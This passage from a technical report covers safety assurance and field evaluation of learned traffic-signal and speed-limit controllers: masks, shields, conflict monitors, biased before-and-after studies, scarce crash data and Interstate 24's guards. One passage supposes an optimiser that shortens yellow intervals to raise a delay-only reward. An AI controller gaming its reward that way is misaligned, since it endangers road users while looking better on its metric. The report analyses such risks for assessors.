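where τ is how long the green has lasted. With a minimum of 10 seconds and a green that has lasted 6, the mask leaves one option, to keep the current phase, even if the network gives the side street a probability of 0.9. *Adaptive Traffic Signal Control based on Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025) uses masks to impose the ring-and-barrier rules too. This takes some bookkeeping, since the program has to track both the phase each ring is showing and the phase it is committed to next.

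Shielding extends the idea to rules that an action would break later. Engineers write down the rule and a model of how the signals can change, and the shield removes any action after which the rule can no longer hold. For example, suppose no pedestrian may wait more than 120 seconds, and one has already waited 105. Switching to a left-turn phase would not break the rule immediately, but the switch takes 5 seconds, the left turn's minimum green takes 10 and the next change takes 5, so the pedestrian would wait at least 125 seconds for the walk signal. A shield would remove the left turn from the options, while a mask that checks only the current green would allow it.

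Some systems correct the choice afterwards. In *LLM-Augmented Traffic Signal Control with LSTM-Based Traffic State Prediction* (2026), a filter shortens any green that a language model proposes beyond the maximum length. This gives the same protection, but frequent corrections can disrupt training because the policy is scored on actions it did not choose.

A penalty in the reward is weaker than any of these because the forbidden action stays available. Suppose changing the signal too early saves 12 waiting cars 10 seconds each, a total of 120 vehicle-seconds, and the penalty is 100. The policy gains 20 by breaking the rule. A penalty of 10,000 removes that incentive, but the policy is still an approximation fitted to examples and can choose the forbidden action in a situation that training rarely covered.

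*SafeLight* (Du, Ye and colleagues, 2022) compared a filter with a penalty in the SUMO simulator. Its safety rule covered permissive left turns, in which drivers turn across oncoming traffic when they find a gap, and treated them as unsafe if, for example, oncoming traffic was faster than 45 miles per hour. The filter turned an unsafe left-turn signal red, and the penalty lowered the score when the policy's preferences departed from the rule. To produce enough crashes to count, the team made simulated drivers more likely to ignore vehicles already in the junction. The table gives averages over ten runs.

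| Controller | Average delay (seconds) | Collisions per run |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed-time | 27.4 | 7.0 |
| Learned, no safety rule | 10.7 | 24.5 |
| Learned, with filter | 16.6 | 0.2 |
| Learned, with penalty | 16.6 | 0.0 |

The penalty did at least as well as the filter, which seems to contradict the ranking above. Du and colleagues traced the filter's remaining collisions to the yellow phase. In one case, a car turned left on green while an oncoming car entered on yellow. The filter's left-turn rule did not cover that situation, and a filter guarantees only the rules it contains. The penalty apparently steered the policy away from such situations at this junction, but it does not guarantee the same at other junctions.

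### The argument that the safety layer is enough

The controller's limits and the monitor together suggest an argument that would make most further assurance unnecessary:

1. The signal controller enforces the time limits and permitted sequences, whatever the learned controller requests.
2. If conflicting greens appear anyway, the monitor ends them.
3. Signals cause collisions only by showing conflicting greens.
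4. So a learned controller cannot cause a collision.

The argument is partly right, because a table of 28 pairs can rule out crossing greens without anyone having to analyse a neural network. Its conclusion, however, depends on all three premises.

Whether a signal controller enforces its limits depends on the product. In *A Systematic Security Analysis of Traffic Signal Controllers*, Gao and Liu (2026) tested three controllers with public source code, none of which used machine learning. Helsinki has used one in street trials, and a US-funded team tried another at a junction in Orlando. Gao and Liu found 17 faults, seven of which arose without an attacker, in ordinary operation or after a component failure. The conflict table of one controller, openTLC, lacked three pairs of crossing movements, and in the test both movements in each pair went green together. Another controller ran through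 17 phase changes in its first eight seconds, some with conflicting greens. The third accepted a pedestrian clearance time of zero, which cut the crossing time from 10 seconds to 5.

These are research systems, so the results are weak evidence of how often commercial controllers fail. Gao and Liu also ran the software without a cabinet monitor. A monitor would probably have caught the conflicting greens that lasted, but it would not have caught the shortened crossing time. If an engineer had copied openTLC's incomplete table into it, the monitor would have allowed the crossing greens too.

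The premise also depends on the limits staying where engineers set them, and many controllers accept new limits over the same link that carries commands. Suppose an optimiser may adjust every timing parameter and its reward counts only delay. Cutting the yellow from 4.3 to 3.0 seconds frees 1.3 seconds of green at every change, so the score improves. The monitor doesn't trip, even though the yellow is now too short for the road's speed. A changed yellow may not look suspicious either, because guidance from the US committee on traffic control devices, NCUTCD (2004), allows one controller to use different yellows in different timing plans. *Guidelines for Traffic Signal Vehicle Change and Clearance Intervals* (2024), from Colorado's CDOT, reserves engineering judgement for professional engineers. The simplest protection is to give the learned system no write access to the limits, just as fixed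 guards bound the speed limits that the learned controller on Interstate 24 can post.

**Collisions without conflicting greens.** The third premise is the weakest, because many crashes at junctions happen while every lamp shows a permitted colour.

Red-light running is the clearest example of a risk that the fixed safety layer does not remove. The all-red interval protects against a driver who enters at the end of the yellow. On the 45-mile-per-hour road, a driver who enters a second into the red is still in the junction until a second after the side street's green begins. Signal timing affects how many drivers run the red. Safe Home Alabama's *Evaluating the Safety Effects of Automated Traffic Signal Performance Measures* (2026) summarises evidence that retiming signals from field data reduces both red-light running and the number of greens too short to clear the queue. A learned controller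 that repeatedly leaves a short queue behind gives the drivers in it a reason to follow the car in front through the red.

Rear-end crashes depend on how often the signal changes. When a yellow appears, some drivers between about 2.5 and 5.5 seconds from the line brake and others continue, so the driver behind a stopping car may not stop. With 900 cars an hour in one direction, an average of 0.75 cars are in that zone at any moment. A 70-second cycle produces about 51 yellows an hour, so about 39 drivers an hour are in the zone when a yellow appears. A policy that alternates 10-second greens with 5-second changes also obeys a 10-second minimum green, but it produces 120 yellows an hour and raises the number of drivers to 90.

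Permissive turns deliberately give crossing paths a green at the same time, so engineers have to programme the monitor to accept them. *DeCoR* (2026) describes its phases as non-conflicting combinations of vehicle and pedestrian movements, yet it always permits right turns and lets left turns run with the straight-ahead green. A driver turning right may cross the path of a pedestrian who has the walk signal. In Du and colleagues' simulation, the learned controller without a safety rule had three and a half times as many collisions as fixed timing. The simulated drivers were programmed to be reckless, so the ratio won't apply to real streets, but the result shows that the choice of phases alone can change the number of crashes.

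Pedestrians who get tired of waiting at a long red signal cross while cars have a legitimate green. In one of Gao and Liu's tests, steady demand on one phase kept a conflicting phase unserved for 600 seconds. If the unserved phase had included a crossing, a pedestrian would have waited ten minutes without the monitor registering a fault.

Queues can create danger away from the junction. Suppose a railway crosses the side street 250 feet behind the stop line. At about 25 feet per car, ten cars fill the lane to the tracks, and at 300 cars an hour they arrive in two minutes. If the controller keeps the side street red that long, the next driver stops on the tracks. Where engineers have linked the railway to the signal, an approaching train overrides normal timing so that the queue can clear, and the learned controller must not be able to delay that response. Queues are also dangerous on a motorway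 exit, because once about 40 cars fill a 1,000-foot ramp, drivers on the motorway meet stationary traffic. A detector near the top of the ramp can trigger a longer green by fixed rule, but engineers have to install one.

In most of these crashes a driver or pedestrian broke a rule, which may well decide who pays, and ordinary signals have the same hazards. For assurance, however, what matters is how the crash rate changes when the learned controller takes over, and the fixed layer does nothing to hold that rate steady. The controller's limits and the monitor apply to what the lamps show from one moment to the next, while most of these hazards depend on how often the lights change, how long people wait and how far the queues reach.

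### What hardware tests and proofs have checked

In hardware-in-the-loop testing, a real signal controller directs simulated traffic. Zhang, Zachár and colleagues (2026), in *Enabling Real-Time Phase Control in Traffic Signal Hardware-in-the-Loop Simulation*, connected the SUMO traffic simulator to a commercial controller in a laboratory cabinet without lamps. Their software translates a requested phase pair into a standard command, checks it for conflicts and polls the controller until the new green appears. With a 3-second yellow and 2 seconds of all-red, each change took 5.18 to 5.20 seconds. The software added less than a millisecond on average before sending a command.

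The test showed that the hardware carried out the requested phases after a full clearance. It did not measure collisions or trigger the conflict monitor. After a communication failure or a stuck transition, the software stops sending commands until someone resets it. Because the software is the only source of calls, the controller would presumably stay on its current green, so a street installation would need ordinary detectors as a fallback. The conflict table printed in the paper marks the eight compatible pairs as the conflicting ones. The running code must differ, since the printed table would have blocked every pair in the test, but an assessor would want to see the code.

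Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *MDRC*, tested a learned controller at a junction in an unnamed city. It used data from four radars to recommend a phase every second, and a roadside computer checked each recommendation before passing it to a commercial controller. The system ran for 9.16 hours and produced a decision in 32,319 of 32,388 cycles. None of its recommendations fell outside the signal plan. By a common statistical rule, zero errors in n independent trials is compatible with a true error rate of up to 3/n, here about one in 10,800. At one decision a second, that could still mean a recommendation outside the plan every three hours, which is a good reason to keep the fixed check.

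A mathematical proof guarantees only the specific property proved. *Stability-Preserving Reinforcement Learning for Heterogeneity-Aware Composite Max-Pressure Traffic Signal Control* (2026) lets a learned policy adjust the weights of several max-pressure rules. It proves that the combined rule keeps the maximum stability of ordinary max pressure, provided that the weights stay in the permitted range and the policy uses no future information. Retraining the policy does not invalidate the proof. However, the proof only shows that queues stay bounded, and a bounded queue can still be long enough to reach a railway.

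*Verification of Autonomous Neural Car Control with KeYmaera X* (2025) uses formal methods to prove that a control model for straight-line motorway driving is safe for every parameter value, and identifies all the unsafe behaviours of two neural networks. Proving that a signal guard never gives crossing traffic green at the same time should be easier, because the lights have few combinations and a model checker, a program that explores every state a design can reach, can check them all. Designers of learned signals have not always done such a proof. *Unified Optimization of Traffic Signal and Lane Channelization for an Isolated Intersection* (2026) acknowledges that its controller still needs a more rigorous shield against dangerous changes.

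*Safety testing and enhancement of urban traffic signals for safe deployment* (Zhang, Nassir and colleagues, 2026) addresses hazards that depend on road users. It uses a second learned system to search a simulated junction for a controller's failures, and it describes systematic safety validation before deployment as underexplored. The search can find dangerous patterns that no rule covers, but its results depend on how realistically the simulated drivers and pedestrians behave. A proof about red-light running would also depend on realistic behaviour, because it would need a model of when drivers decide to run the light.

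## What field trials of learned signal timing have shown

Anyone who tests a signal system on real traffic has to estimate what would have happened without it, because a field trial, unlike a simulator, cannot run the same hour of traffic under both the old and new controllers. Published gains range from 1 percent to more than 40 percent, and differences in how studies make that estimate probably explain much of the spread.

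### Estimating what traffic would have done

In a before-and-after study, evaluators measure traffic for a while, switch the new system on, measure again and credit the system with the difference. The system also gets the credit for anything else that changed. Take a street that stands at red for 40 seconds (R) of each 70-second cycle (C). As long as its queue clears every cycle, the queue formula used earlier for pedestrian crossings gives an average delay per car of

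R² / 2C(1 − q/s)

If the arrival rate q falls from 35 to 30 percent of the release rate s, as it might when schools close, the delay drops from 17.6 to 16.3 seconds, a 7 percent improvement with no change to the signal.

Seasonal changes in traffic could distort a before-and-after comparison in Manchester, New Hampshire. Kurrant's *City Of Manchester Activates Smart Traffic Signals* (2026) reports that a consultancy collected baseline data in July 2026 and that the city activated cameras at 22 junctions on 25 July. If the city compares that July with an October, returning school traffic could hide a real gain. Other improvements to a road can have the opposite effect, making the gain from new signal timing look larger than it is. City of Hayward's *Smart tech improving traffic flow on Tennyson Road, Winton Avenue/D Street* (2026) reports that morning traffic on one Californian road sped up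 by 43 percent after the city introduced adaptive timing, but the city also upgraded related infrastructure there.

Regression to the mean is harder to spot because it can happen without any change on the street. Engineers tend to install new equipment where things have been going badly, and a bad year is partly bad luck. Kurrant gives an average of six crashes a year for each of the 31 junctions that Manchester considered. If all 31 had that same underlying risk, about five would record nine or more crashes in a given year by chance alone, and those five would average ten. If the city put new signals at those five, crashes there would fall by about 40 percent the next year even if the signals did nothing. Picking the junctions with the worst recent queues has the same effect on delay.

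Some teams choose their comparison period carefully to limit these errors. *Coping with Large Traffic Volumes in Schedule-Driven Traffic Signal Control* (2019) describes a test of a revised scheduling method at 23 Pittsburgh junctions during the evening rush on three weekdays in July 2016. The team compared those days with the same weekdays a week earlier, when the junctions ran an earlier version of the method, so neither the season nor an outdated plan can explain the result. Queues were 15 percent shorter with the revised method. But the test covered only six hours of traffic under each version, so one rainstorm or ball game could account for the difference.

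*An Offline Meta Black-box Optimization Framework for Adaptive Design* (2024) reports on 26 signals that a learned optimiser retimed in an unnamed district. The team compared the results with the week of the same month that had the most similar traffic, and found better flow in most hours. A similar week is a better baseline than an arbitrary one, but this method still lets the researchers choose their own baseline.

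Alternating the two controllers daily, which statisticians call a switchback experiment, deals with most of these problems. The new controller runs on Monday, the old one on Tuesday, and so on. Because a week has an odd number of days, each weekday falls once under each controller every two weeks. A slow seasonal trend also affects both controllers almost equally. *Unbiased Experiments in Congested Networks* (2021) compares this design with before-and-after analysis on computer networks, where traffic also queues for limited capacity. Before-and-after analysis gave false positives for most of the measures, while alternating days gave none.

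Alternation also has a weakness, because one controller's effects can carry over into the other's turn. *Data-Driven Switchback Experiments* (2024) examines this carryover on ride-hailing platforms. If a junction switched controllers at 8:00, the queue left by the old one would count against the new one, so the best time to switch is at night. Drivers may also take days to notice that a junction has become faster and change their route, and daily switching would miss that effect. Weekly switching, used in the Traffic-R1 deployment, captures more of it but gives fewer comparisons.

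### Outdated plans and fresh ones

Even a well-designed trial can overstate a system's benefit if the baseline is poor. Suppose a learned controller brings average delay at a junction to 28 seconds, where a newly retimed fixed plan would give 30 seconds and a well-tuned actuated signal 28.5. Suppose too that the fixed plan's delay grows by 3 percent a year as the plan ages, in line with the Department for Transport's estimate.

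| Baseline | Delay under the baseline (seconds) | Apparent gain from the learned controller |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed plan, ten years old | 40.3 | 31 percent |
| Fixed plan, just retimed | 30.0 | 7 percent |
| Well-tuned actuated signal | 28.5 | 2 percent |

All three percentages are correct, but only the lower two help a city choose between buying the controller and paying an engineer to retime the signals.

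Henry Liu, a University of Michigan engineer, is developing a tool similar to Green Light. In an early test in Birmingham, Michigan, Liu's tool cut time spent at junctions by up to 20 percent and stops by up to 30 percent. Liu told Scientific American that the gains were large because the town had fixed timings based on old traffic counts. Kurrant reports that FHWA's benchmark for adaptive control is an average gain of more than 10 percent, rising above 50 percent only where the existing plans were severely outdated.

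### Trials in Britain, California and China

Cities use the label "AI" for different arrangements. The British trials are the clearest cases of a learned controller on live streets. Highways News' *Three years of developing AI for traffic signals*, a 2021 account by the vendor VivaCity, describes a policy that the company trained by reinforcement learning in a simulator calibrated with data from its own camera sensors. The policy then controlled signals at junctions in Greater Manchester using live sensor data. These trials were early, as Kwesiga and colleagues wrote in 2026 that several challenges remained before such controllers were ready for field use.

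US DOT's *A Real-Time AI-Assisted Traffic Signal Control System in San Anselmo, California* (2026) describes a system at the Hub, a junction in the small town. The system tracks road users, simulates the next moments of traffic up to ten times a second and picks the best timing from a set of allowed plans. It searches through options, and the report gives no sign of a policy fitted to past experience, so the learned part is probably the sensing.

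The two Chinese systems use trained models, but the models' exact role is less clear. Beijing Daily's *北京19个路口上线AI红绿灯，拥堵指数下降约19%* (2026) reports that in Beijing's Haidian district a large model analyses flows and queues, and the platform can produce about 200 timing plans in 50 seconds. It may lengthen a green by 1 to 15 seconds. The Shanghai government's *AI takes the wheel in Shanghai's traffic battle* (2026) describes a model, trained on more than 950,000 pieces of professional knowledge, that finds the causes of congestion and proposes remedies.

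| Site and period | Baseline | Who reported the result | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Salford, one junction, 2021 | Not stated | Vendor and public partners | Journey times down 23 percent |
| Cambridge, pilot in 2020–2022 | Recalibrated MOVA | Vendor and public partners | Journey times down 1 percent |
| San Anselmo, one junction, from August 2025 | Earlier timings | Vendor | Peak waits down about 30 percent |
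| Haidian, 13 junctions, 2025–2026 | Apparently fixed timing | Not stated | Speed up about 21 percent |
| Shanghai, 360 junctions, reported January 2026 | Not stated | City police | Speed up 12.9 percent |

The two British rows are close to a real version of the worked example, since the same company supplied both systems. VivaCity's first results in Greater Manchester were better than the Salford figure, with journey times on key routes down by 30 percent. Its controller ran one junction from 7 am to 7 pm without human monitoring, in an A/B test against a control method not named in the account. According to the same account, SCOOT often loses up to 30 percent of its performance over time because recalibration is expensive. Comparison with a neglected baseline could therefore produce a gain of that size by itself.

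The baseline in Cambridge was stronger. Connecting Cambridgeshire's *Smart Signals Pilot presentation* (2021) set out a 12-month pilot at one junction that ran under MOVA and a group of junctions around Hills Road that ran under SCOOT. MOVA (Microprocessor Optimised Vehicle Actuation) is a handwritten method that adjusts green times at individual junctions. Connecting Cambridgeshire quotes VivaCity's chief executive as saying that journey times for motor traffic were similar to those under a "top-performing recalibrated" MOVA system. VivaCity puts the gain at 1 percent. Neither organisation gives a separate figure against SCOOT.

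Pedestrians in Cambridge gained more. VivaCity reports that they spent 30 percent less time waiting when the system used its crowd counts to give them priority. Those counts come from the cameras, so the sensors may account for more of the gain than the learned policy. The published results don't show whether a handwritten rule using the same counts would have done as well.

In San Anselmo, the reported 30 percent cut in waiting time probably applies only to peak hours, with a smaller gain over the whole day. Governing's *Can Artificial Intelligence Fix Small-Town Traffic?* gives the figure for peak hours, but US DOT's summary leaves out that qualification. The article also reports a saving of more than 90 hours a day across 65,000 vehicles, or about 5 seconds each. If 5 seconds were 30 percent of the average wait, drivers would previously have waited only 17 seconds at what the town calls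 the most congested junction in Marin County.

The baseline may also have been old. The Metropolitan Transportation Commission's *San Anselmo Sir Francis Drake Blvd* describes a project to retime 16 signals on the two roads that meet at the Hub, under a grant from 2013/14. If nobody had retimed them since, and delay grew 3 percent a year as the timings aged, it would have risen 38 percent in eleven years. An ordinary retiming could then have removed 28 percent of the total delay, which is nearly the whole reported gain. However, the town's public works director says attempts to synchronise the Hub have always failed because of its layout, so retiming might have achieved less.

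San Anselmo's assistant public works director called the data on improvements imperfect and said the town was redoing its traffic study to get a like-for-like comparison. Particle.news' *San Anselmo Expands AI Traffic Signals Townwide* reports that the town hired an outside consultant to check the vendor's numbers. The town had already begun installing the system at its other signals.

The Chinese figures cover many more junctions but come with less detail. Beijing Daily contrasts Haidian's system with signals that keep one timing all day. If the 13 junctions worked that way, the baseline was weaker than most fixed-time signals, which use several plans a day. Shanghai's 12.9 percent may include the effects of measures other than signal timing. At one junction near a hospital, the model traced congestion to a full car park, the city began switching the direction of some lanes to match the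 heavier flow, and average speed rose from 17.5 to 26.4 kilometres an hour. That result is useful, but it is evidence about lane changes rather than signal timing.

ITU's *Beijing’s autonomous intelligent signal light, China (People’s Republic of)* reports a third Chinese case, in the Tongzhou district, where average speed rose by 15.6 percent and average travel time on major roads fell by 32.5 percent. The two figures presumably cover different roads or hours, because on a fixed route a 15.6 percent higher speed shortens the trip by only 13.5 percent.

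Small trials can be easier to interpret because less changes at once. In El Salvador City in the Philippines, Maureal tested a controller at three junctions that estimates queues from cabinet-mounted cameras and shifts green time between phases. It did not change the cycle length, clearance intervals or pedestrian times. Delay per vehicle fell by 18 to 32 percent against a fixed 125-second plan, and none of that gain came from shorter crossing times. However, this was a before-and-after study with a weak baseline.

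### Green Light and the independent check

Google first presented Green Light's results as potential reductions. Matias (2023), in *Project Green Light's work to reduce urban emissions using AI*, reported "up to" 30 percent fewer stops and 10 percent lower emissions. The stops figure came from Google's own before-and-after comparison of tests in 2022 and 2023. The emissions figure came from a model that treated all traffic as one type of fuel-burning vehicle.

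Boston provides the best outside check on those claims. INRIX's evaluation with the City of Boston found 20 percent fewer unnecessary stops on average, and about 34 percent fewer at one of the best sites. "Up to 30 percent" was therefore fair for good locations, but about one and a half times the average. The figure in the Cities Today headline, *Boston uses AI to reduce stop-go traffic by 50 percent*, came from a single junction.

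Having a second company measure the same change doesn't remove regression to the mean. Boston used the program at congestion hotspots, where some improvement was likely anyway. The 13.5 percent average reduction in delay may also exclude the third of locations where the city later reversed the change. If so, and if those locations gained nothing, the expected gain from a new proposal is about 9 percent.

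Vancouver could get a cleaner result because its pilot, according to Daily Hive, runs until the end of 2027. That is long enough to compare two autumns or to alternate old and new timings. Under the current program, Google measures the results.

### Systems that agencies switched off

Adaptive systems written by hand have the longest record of failure. *Before and After-Implementation Studies of Advanced Signal Control Technologies in Florida* (Elefteriadou, Manjunatha and colleagues, 2019) covers eight corridors where two commercial products, InSync and SynchroGreen, replaced timing plans set by time of day. Travel time along the main roads fell by 9 percent on average. Queues on the side streets grew by 17 percent, although about as many cars got through from those streets as before.

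On one of the eight, Newberry Road in Gainesville, traffic got worse and the system was removed. The road has more than eight signals a mile, and across the study the gains were larger where junctions were farther apart. The product used there, SynchroGreen, had cut delay by more than 35 percent on a corridor in Seminole County, Florida, so results at a vendor's best site are a poor guide to results elsewhere. In Boca Raton, SynchroGreen cut travel time by 2 to 9 percent on three of four road sections, and few of those improvements were statistically significant.

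A National Academies survey of agencies, published in 2010, lists other reasons for shutdowns. Some agencies had badly placed detectors, and some found no benefit. Others could not make the system work alongside ramp meters, the signals that limit how fast cars enter a motorway. Budget cuts and staff transfers also coincided with roadworks that tore out many detectors. About 90 percent of agencies with 50 or more adaptive junctions would have installed the same system again, compared with 47 percent of smaller agencies, most likely because the larger ones had more staff and vendor attention. US DOT's *Be sure to conduct a detailed evaluation* (2012) draws on the survey to recommend trying well-coordinated actuated control first, because it may be enough.

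These problems would affect a learned controller at least as much, since it also depends on detectors and on people who understand it. A study for the State of Oregon found performance problems in more than half of the loop detectors it covered and recommended continual monitoring. Survey respondents complained that their adaptive systems behaved in ways that were hard to explain and sometimes skipped phases.

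Reports of trouble with systems sold as AI are less detailed. heise's *Traffic control* mentions that AI signals in the German towns of Essenbach and Hamm annoy drivers, but it gives no measurements. Kurrant reports that Amsterdam suspended an AI signal programme after the Dutch data protection regulator intervened, though the failure there was in privacy rather than signal timing.

None of these accounts attributes a crash or gridlock to a learned signal controller. This is some evidence against major failures, because a system that repeatedly gave conflicting greens or gridlocked a city centre would probably make the news. It is weak evidence against smaller harms, because crash reports normally describe what the drivers did and seldom mention which software was timing the lights. The agencies that switched systems off also gave the 2010 survey few details, and cities and vendors write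 most of the public accounts of systems that stay on.

### Why crash evidence is so scarce

Delay is easy to measure because every car adds to the sample, and the Hub gets 65,000 a day. But a single junction with six crashes a year provides very little crash data. If a new controller had no effect on crashes, the junction would still have about a 44 percent chance of recording fewer crashes in the year after installation than in the year before. If the controller prevented 13 percent of crashes, that chance would rise only to about 54 percent.

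A standard formula gives the number of junction-years of data needed on each side of the comparison:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (a + b) / (a − b)²

Here a and b are the yearly crashes per junction before and after installation. The first constant limits false alarms to 5 percent, and the second gives an 80 percent chance of detecting a real change. With a = 6 and b = 5.2, n is about 137. Manchester's 22 junctions would need more than six years of data both before and after installation. Shanghai's 360 would need less than five months for each period if they had a similar crash rate, though a sound study would run longer to cover the seasons. Shanghai probably already has the data needed to answer the question.

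Crash results conflict even for older adaptive systems. *Developing Crash Modification Factors for Adaptive Signal Control Technologies* (Avelar, Park and colleagues, 2021), a study for FHWA, covered three US states. In Virginia, total crashes fell by 13 percent and fatal and severe crashes by 36 percent. Florida and Texas showed no clear change except a 44 percent fall in rear-end crashes.

Among other methods, the team used empirical Bayes estimation, which corrects for regression to the mean by combining a site's own record with the average for similar sites. For example, if a junction had ten crashes last year and similar junctions averaged six, weighting the two equally gives an expected eight crashes this year. If seven occur, the estimated reduction from the new signals is 12.5 percent, whereas a simple before-and-after comparison would give 30 percent.

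Elefteriadou and colleagues ran into the same scarcity in Florida. Of the six corridors with usable crash data, three improved over both the short and the long comparison periods, one improved over only the short period, and two got worse. The adaptive systems returned 12.8 dollars for each dollar spent with safety benefits included and 5.4 without them. But the calculation weights deaths so heavily that a single one could turn the safety benefit into a loss.

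The published results from Salford, Cambridge, San Anselmo, Haidian, Shanghai and Boston cover speed, delay, stops and waiting but do not compare crashes, unlike the record of the learned speed limits on Interstate 24. Some cities use a more frequent event, such as red-light running, as a stand-in for crashes. West Allis, Wisconsin, announced in September 2026 that red-light running had fallen by 7.4 percent and average delay from 23.6 to 17.6 seconds after an AI-based system took over 12 junctions. Fewer red-light runners should mean fewer angle crashes, but the size of that effect is unknown, and counting them would miss a rise in rear-end crashes or in pedestrians crossing against the signal.

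Current technology would be enough to produce better crash evidence. The Florida researchers took their crash records from an existing state database and sorted them by the date each system went live. If a city published the hours when its learned controller was running the signals, anyone could make the same comparison, and several cities could pool data from their junctions to get a large enough sample, which none of them has alone.

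## Interstate 24: a learned controller setting speed limits

Since 8 March 2024, a learned policy has set the speed limits on part of Interstate 24 near Nashville, Tennessee. The motorway carries more than 160,000 vehicles a day, with stop-and-go traffic in the morning rush hour, and has one of the highest crash rates in the state. The policy's developers have published the algorithm, its guards and the code, and the state and a second university have each evaluated the road, so outsiders can check far more about this system than about the signal trials in Britain, California or China.

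Variable speed limits work partly as a warning. Electronic signs lower the limit before drivers reach a queue, so fewer have to brake hard. On I-24, the signs hang from 67 overhead gantries, about half a mile apart along 17 miles. The Tennessee Department of Transportation (TDOT) switched them on in June 2023 with handwritten rules, which the learned policy replaced nearly nine months later.

### From radar readings to a speed limit

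*Real-World Deployment and Assessment…* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes a system in which each gantry is an agent, a decision-maker with its own inputs. All the agents use the same neural network. Every 30 seconds, each agent receives five numbers. Its own radar sensor provides the average speed of traffic and the occupancy, which is the share of time that a vehicle is in front of the sensor. The next gantry upstream provides the same two readings. The fifth number is the limit that the next gantry downstream has just chosen. The agent then sets a limit of 30, 40, 50, 60 or 70 miles per hour for all lanes.

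An agent has no information about traffic farther away, so information about a queue can only travel upstream through that fifth number. The agents therefore decide in order, starting with the one farthest downstream, so that a warning can pass along the whole row within one 30-second cycle.

The team trained the policy in a traffic simulator on a seven-mile stretch with eight gantries, where a busy on-ramp caused a jam. The reward penalised high limits in congested traffic, and favoured limits that fell smoothly ahead of a queue and high limits when the road was clear. The team set only 5 percent of the simulated drivers to obey the signs, because it expected low compliance on the real road.

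### Four constraints, and one row of signs

US rules allow the speed limit to fall by at most 10 mph from one gantry to the next where the signs are slowing drivers as they approach slower traffic. Action masking enforces this rule by removing from the policy's options every limit more than 10 mph above the one just chosen downstream. Three guards then correct the policy's choice.

The speed-matching guard keeps limits close to the speed of traffic so that operators can explain them to drivers. If the policy picks 30 mph, the guard substitutes the measured speed rounded up to the next multiple of 10, but never more than 10 mph above the limit downstream. If the policy picks 70 mph in dense traffic, the guard also substitutes the rounded speed. It does not change choices of 40, 50 or 60 mph.

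The maximum-speed guard lowers any limit that exceeds the legal maximum for that stretch, which is 70 mph on most of the corridor but 65 or 55 in places. When one gantry shows a higher limit than both its neighbours, the last guard lowers it to the higher of the two neighbouring limits.

In the following invented example, drivers pass the gantries in order from A to F. There is a queue at C, and the maximum speed limit at F is 55.

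| | A | B | C | D | E | F |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic speed (mph) | 63 | 36 | 22 | 54 | 43 | 62 |
| Policy's first choice | 70 | 30 | 30 | 60 | 50 | 70 |
| After masking | 50 | 30 | 30 | 60 | 50 | 70 |
| After speed matching | 50 | 40 | 30 | 60 | 50 | 70 |
| After the maximum | 50 | 40 | 30 | 60 | 50 | 55 |
| Posted, after the jump check | 50 | 40 | 30 | 50 | 50 | 55 |

The software masks and speed-matches each gantry from F back to A. At B, the policy selects 30 mph, but traffic is moving at 36 mph, so the guard raises the limit to 40 mph. A can then show at most 50 mph, although traffic there is still moving at 63 mph. The next gantries upstream can show 60 and then 70 mph, so a 30 mph queue affects the signs for about a mile and a half upstream. After completing the row, the software applies the maximum at F and removes the jump at D.

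Because the published steps apply the maximum after the mask, the sign before a 55 mph stretch can show 70 mph, a drop of 15 mph, which is more than the 10 mph rule allows. That rule may not apply to an ordinary change of limit in free-flowing traffic, and TDOT's software checks every limit again before posting it. An assessor should still test that second check where the maximum changes.

The two published versions of the jump check also differ. In *Field Deployment of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Based Variable Speed Limit Controllers* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), the check lowers the sign to the smaller neighbouring limit, which would put 30 mph at D instead of 50. Both versions remove the jump, but the limit shown to drivers leaving the queue would differ by 20 mph between them. The released code should show which version runs.

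### How a new version reaches the road

After simulation, each version runs in open loop for about a month, computing speed limits from live radar data while the signs still follow the old version. This stage can expose missing data, faulty guards and odd limits, but it can't show how drivers would react to the new limits.

Next, in acceptance testing, the developers connect the new version to TDOT's traffic management software and check its responses against a list. It runs in closed loop only after this testing. Its speed limits then appear on the signs and influence traffic, which affects its next readings. By December 2024, 16 releases had gone through this process. The developers also run a mirror of the production system at Vanderbilt University, which they use to monitor the live system and deal with disruptions quickly.

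With so many releases, an evaluation applies only to the versions running at the time. Accounts of what has changed also conflict. Zhang and colleagues describe a policy trained in simulation, but in the state's evaluation, *ATCMTD Final Report for the TDOT Artificial Intelligence-Based Decision Support System (DSS)*, Castro and Barbour (2025) write that the system now learns from real-world data. If the network itself is retrained, earlier results may not hold.

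The team had intended to build its dataset from the new roadside equipment, but construction delays kept that equipment out of service until June 2023, so the team relied on simulation. The U.S. Department of Transportation's *Validate Field Devices and Data Streams Before Initiating Artificial Intelligence-Based Decision Support* (2026) concludes that model development should ideally wait until the sensors produce reliable data. It also recommends building dashboards early, since even crude ones helped the partners monitor the system.

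### What the 98 percent figure counts

Zhang and colleagues report that the learned policy operates up to 98 percent of the time and that the guards override it for the rest. They examined 34 million decisions from six months of operation and counted those that none of the three guards changed. The figure excludes gantries where the maximum is below 70 mph.

| Share of decisions that no guard changed | All gantries, all day | Only 70 mph gantries, all day | Only 70 mph gantries, peak hours |
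|---|---|---|---|
| Westbound | 81.3 percent | 98.4 percent | 93.0 percent |
| Eastbound | 87.4 percent | 97.6 percent | 86.5 percent |

The network has no input for the local maximum, so in light traffic it outputs 70 everywhere, and the guard corrects this at every gantry with a lower maximum. These overrides account for 16 percent of all westbound decisions. They are harmless, but they show that a fixed rule sets the limit at those gantries for most of the day.

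The all-day average also includes many easy decisions, such as those at three in the morning, when 70 mph is usually right and the guards have nothing to correct. In the eastbound rush hour, when the limits matter most, the guards change about one decision in seven even at the 70 mph gantries.

A choice counts as the policy's own even when the mask has blocked the network's first choice. In the example above, the guards changed the choices at B, D and F, so the choices at the other three gantries would count as the policy's own. At one of those three, A, the mask had blocked the network's first choice. Zhang and colleagues do not report how often that happens on the road.

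A low override rate alone is weak evidence of safety. A policy that always chose 60 mph would never break the step-down rule, trigger the speed-matching guard or create an isolated jump. At the 70 mph gantries its override rate would be zero, even while drivers approached a standing queue under signs showing 60. In their 2024 paper, Zhang and colleagues cite the override rate as evidence that the learned policy copes with real traffic, which differed measurably from the simulator's, but the constant-60 policy would also pass that test.

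The override rate is more useful as an alarm. If overrides rose from 2 to 10 percent in a week with no change in the software, operators would have good reason to check the sensors.

### Whether the signs warn drivers in time

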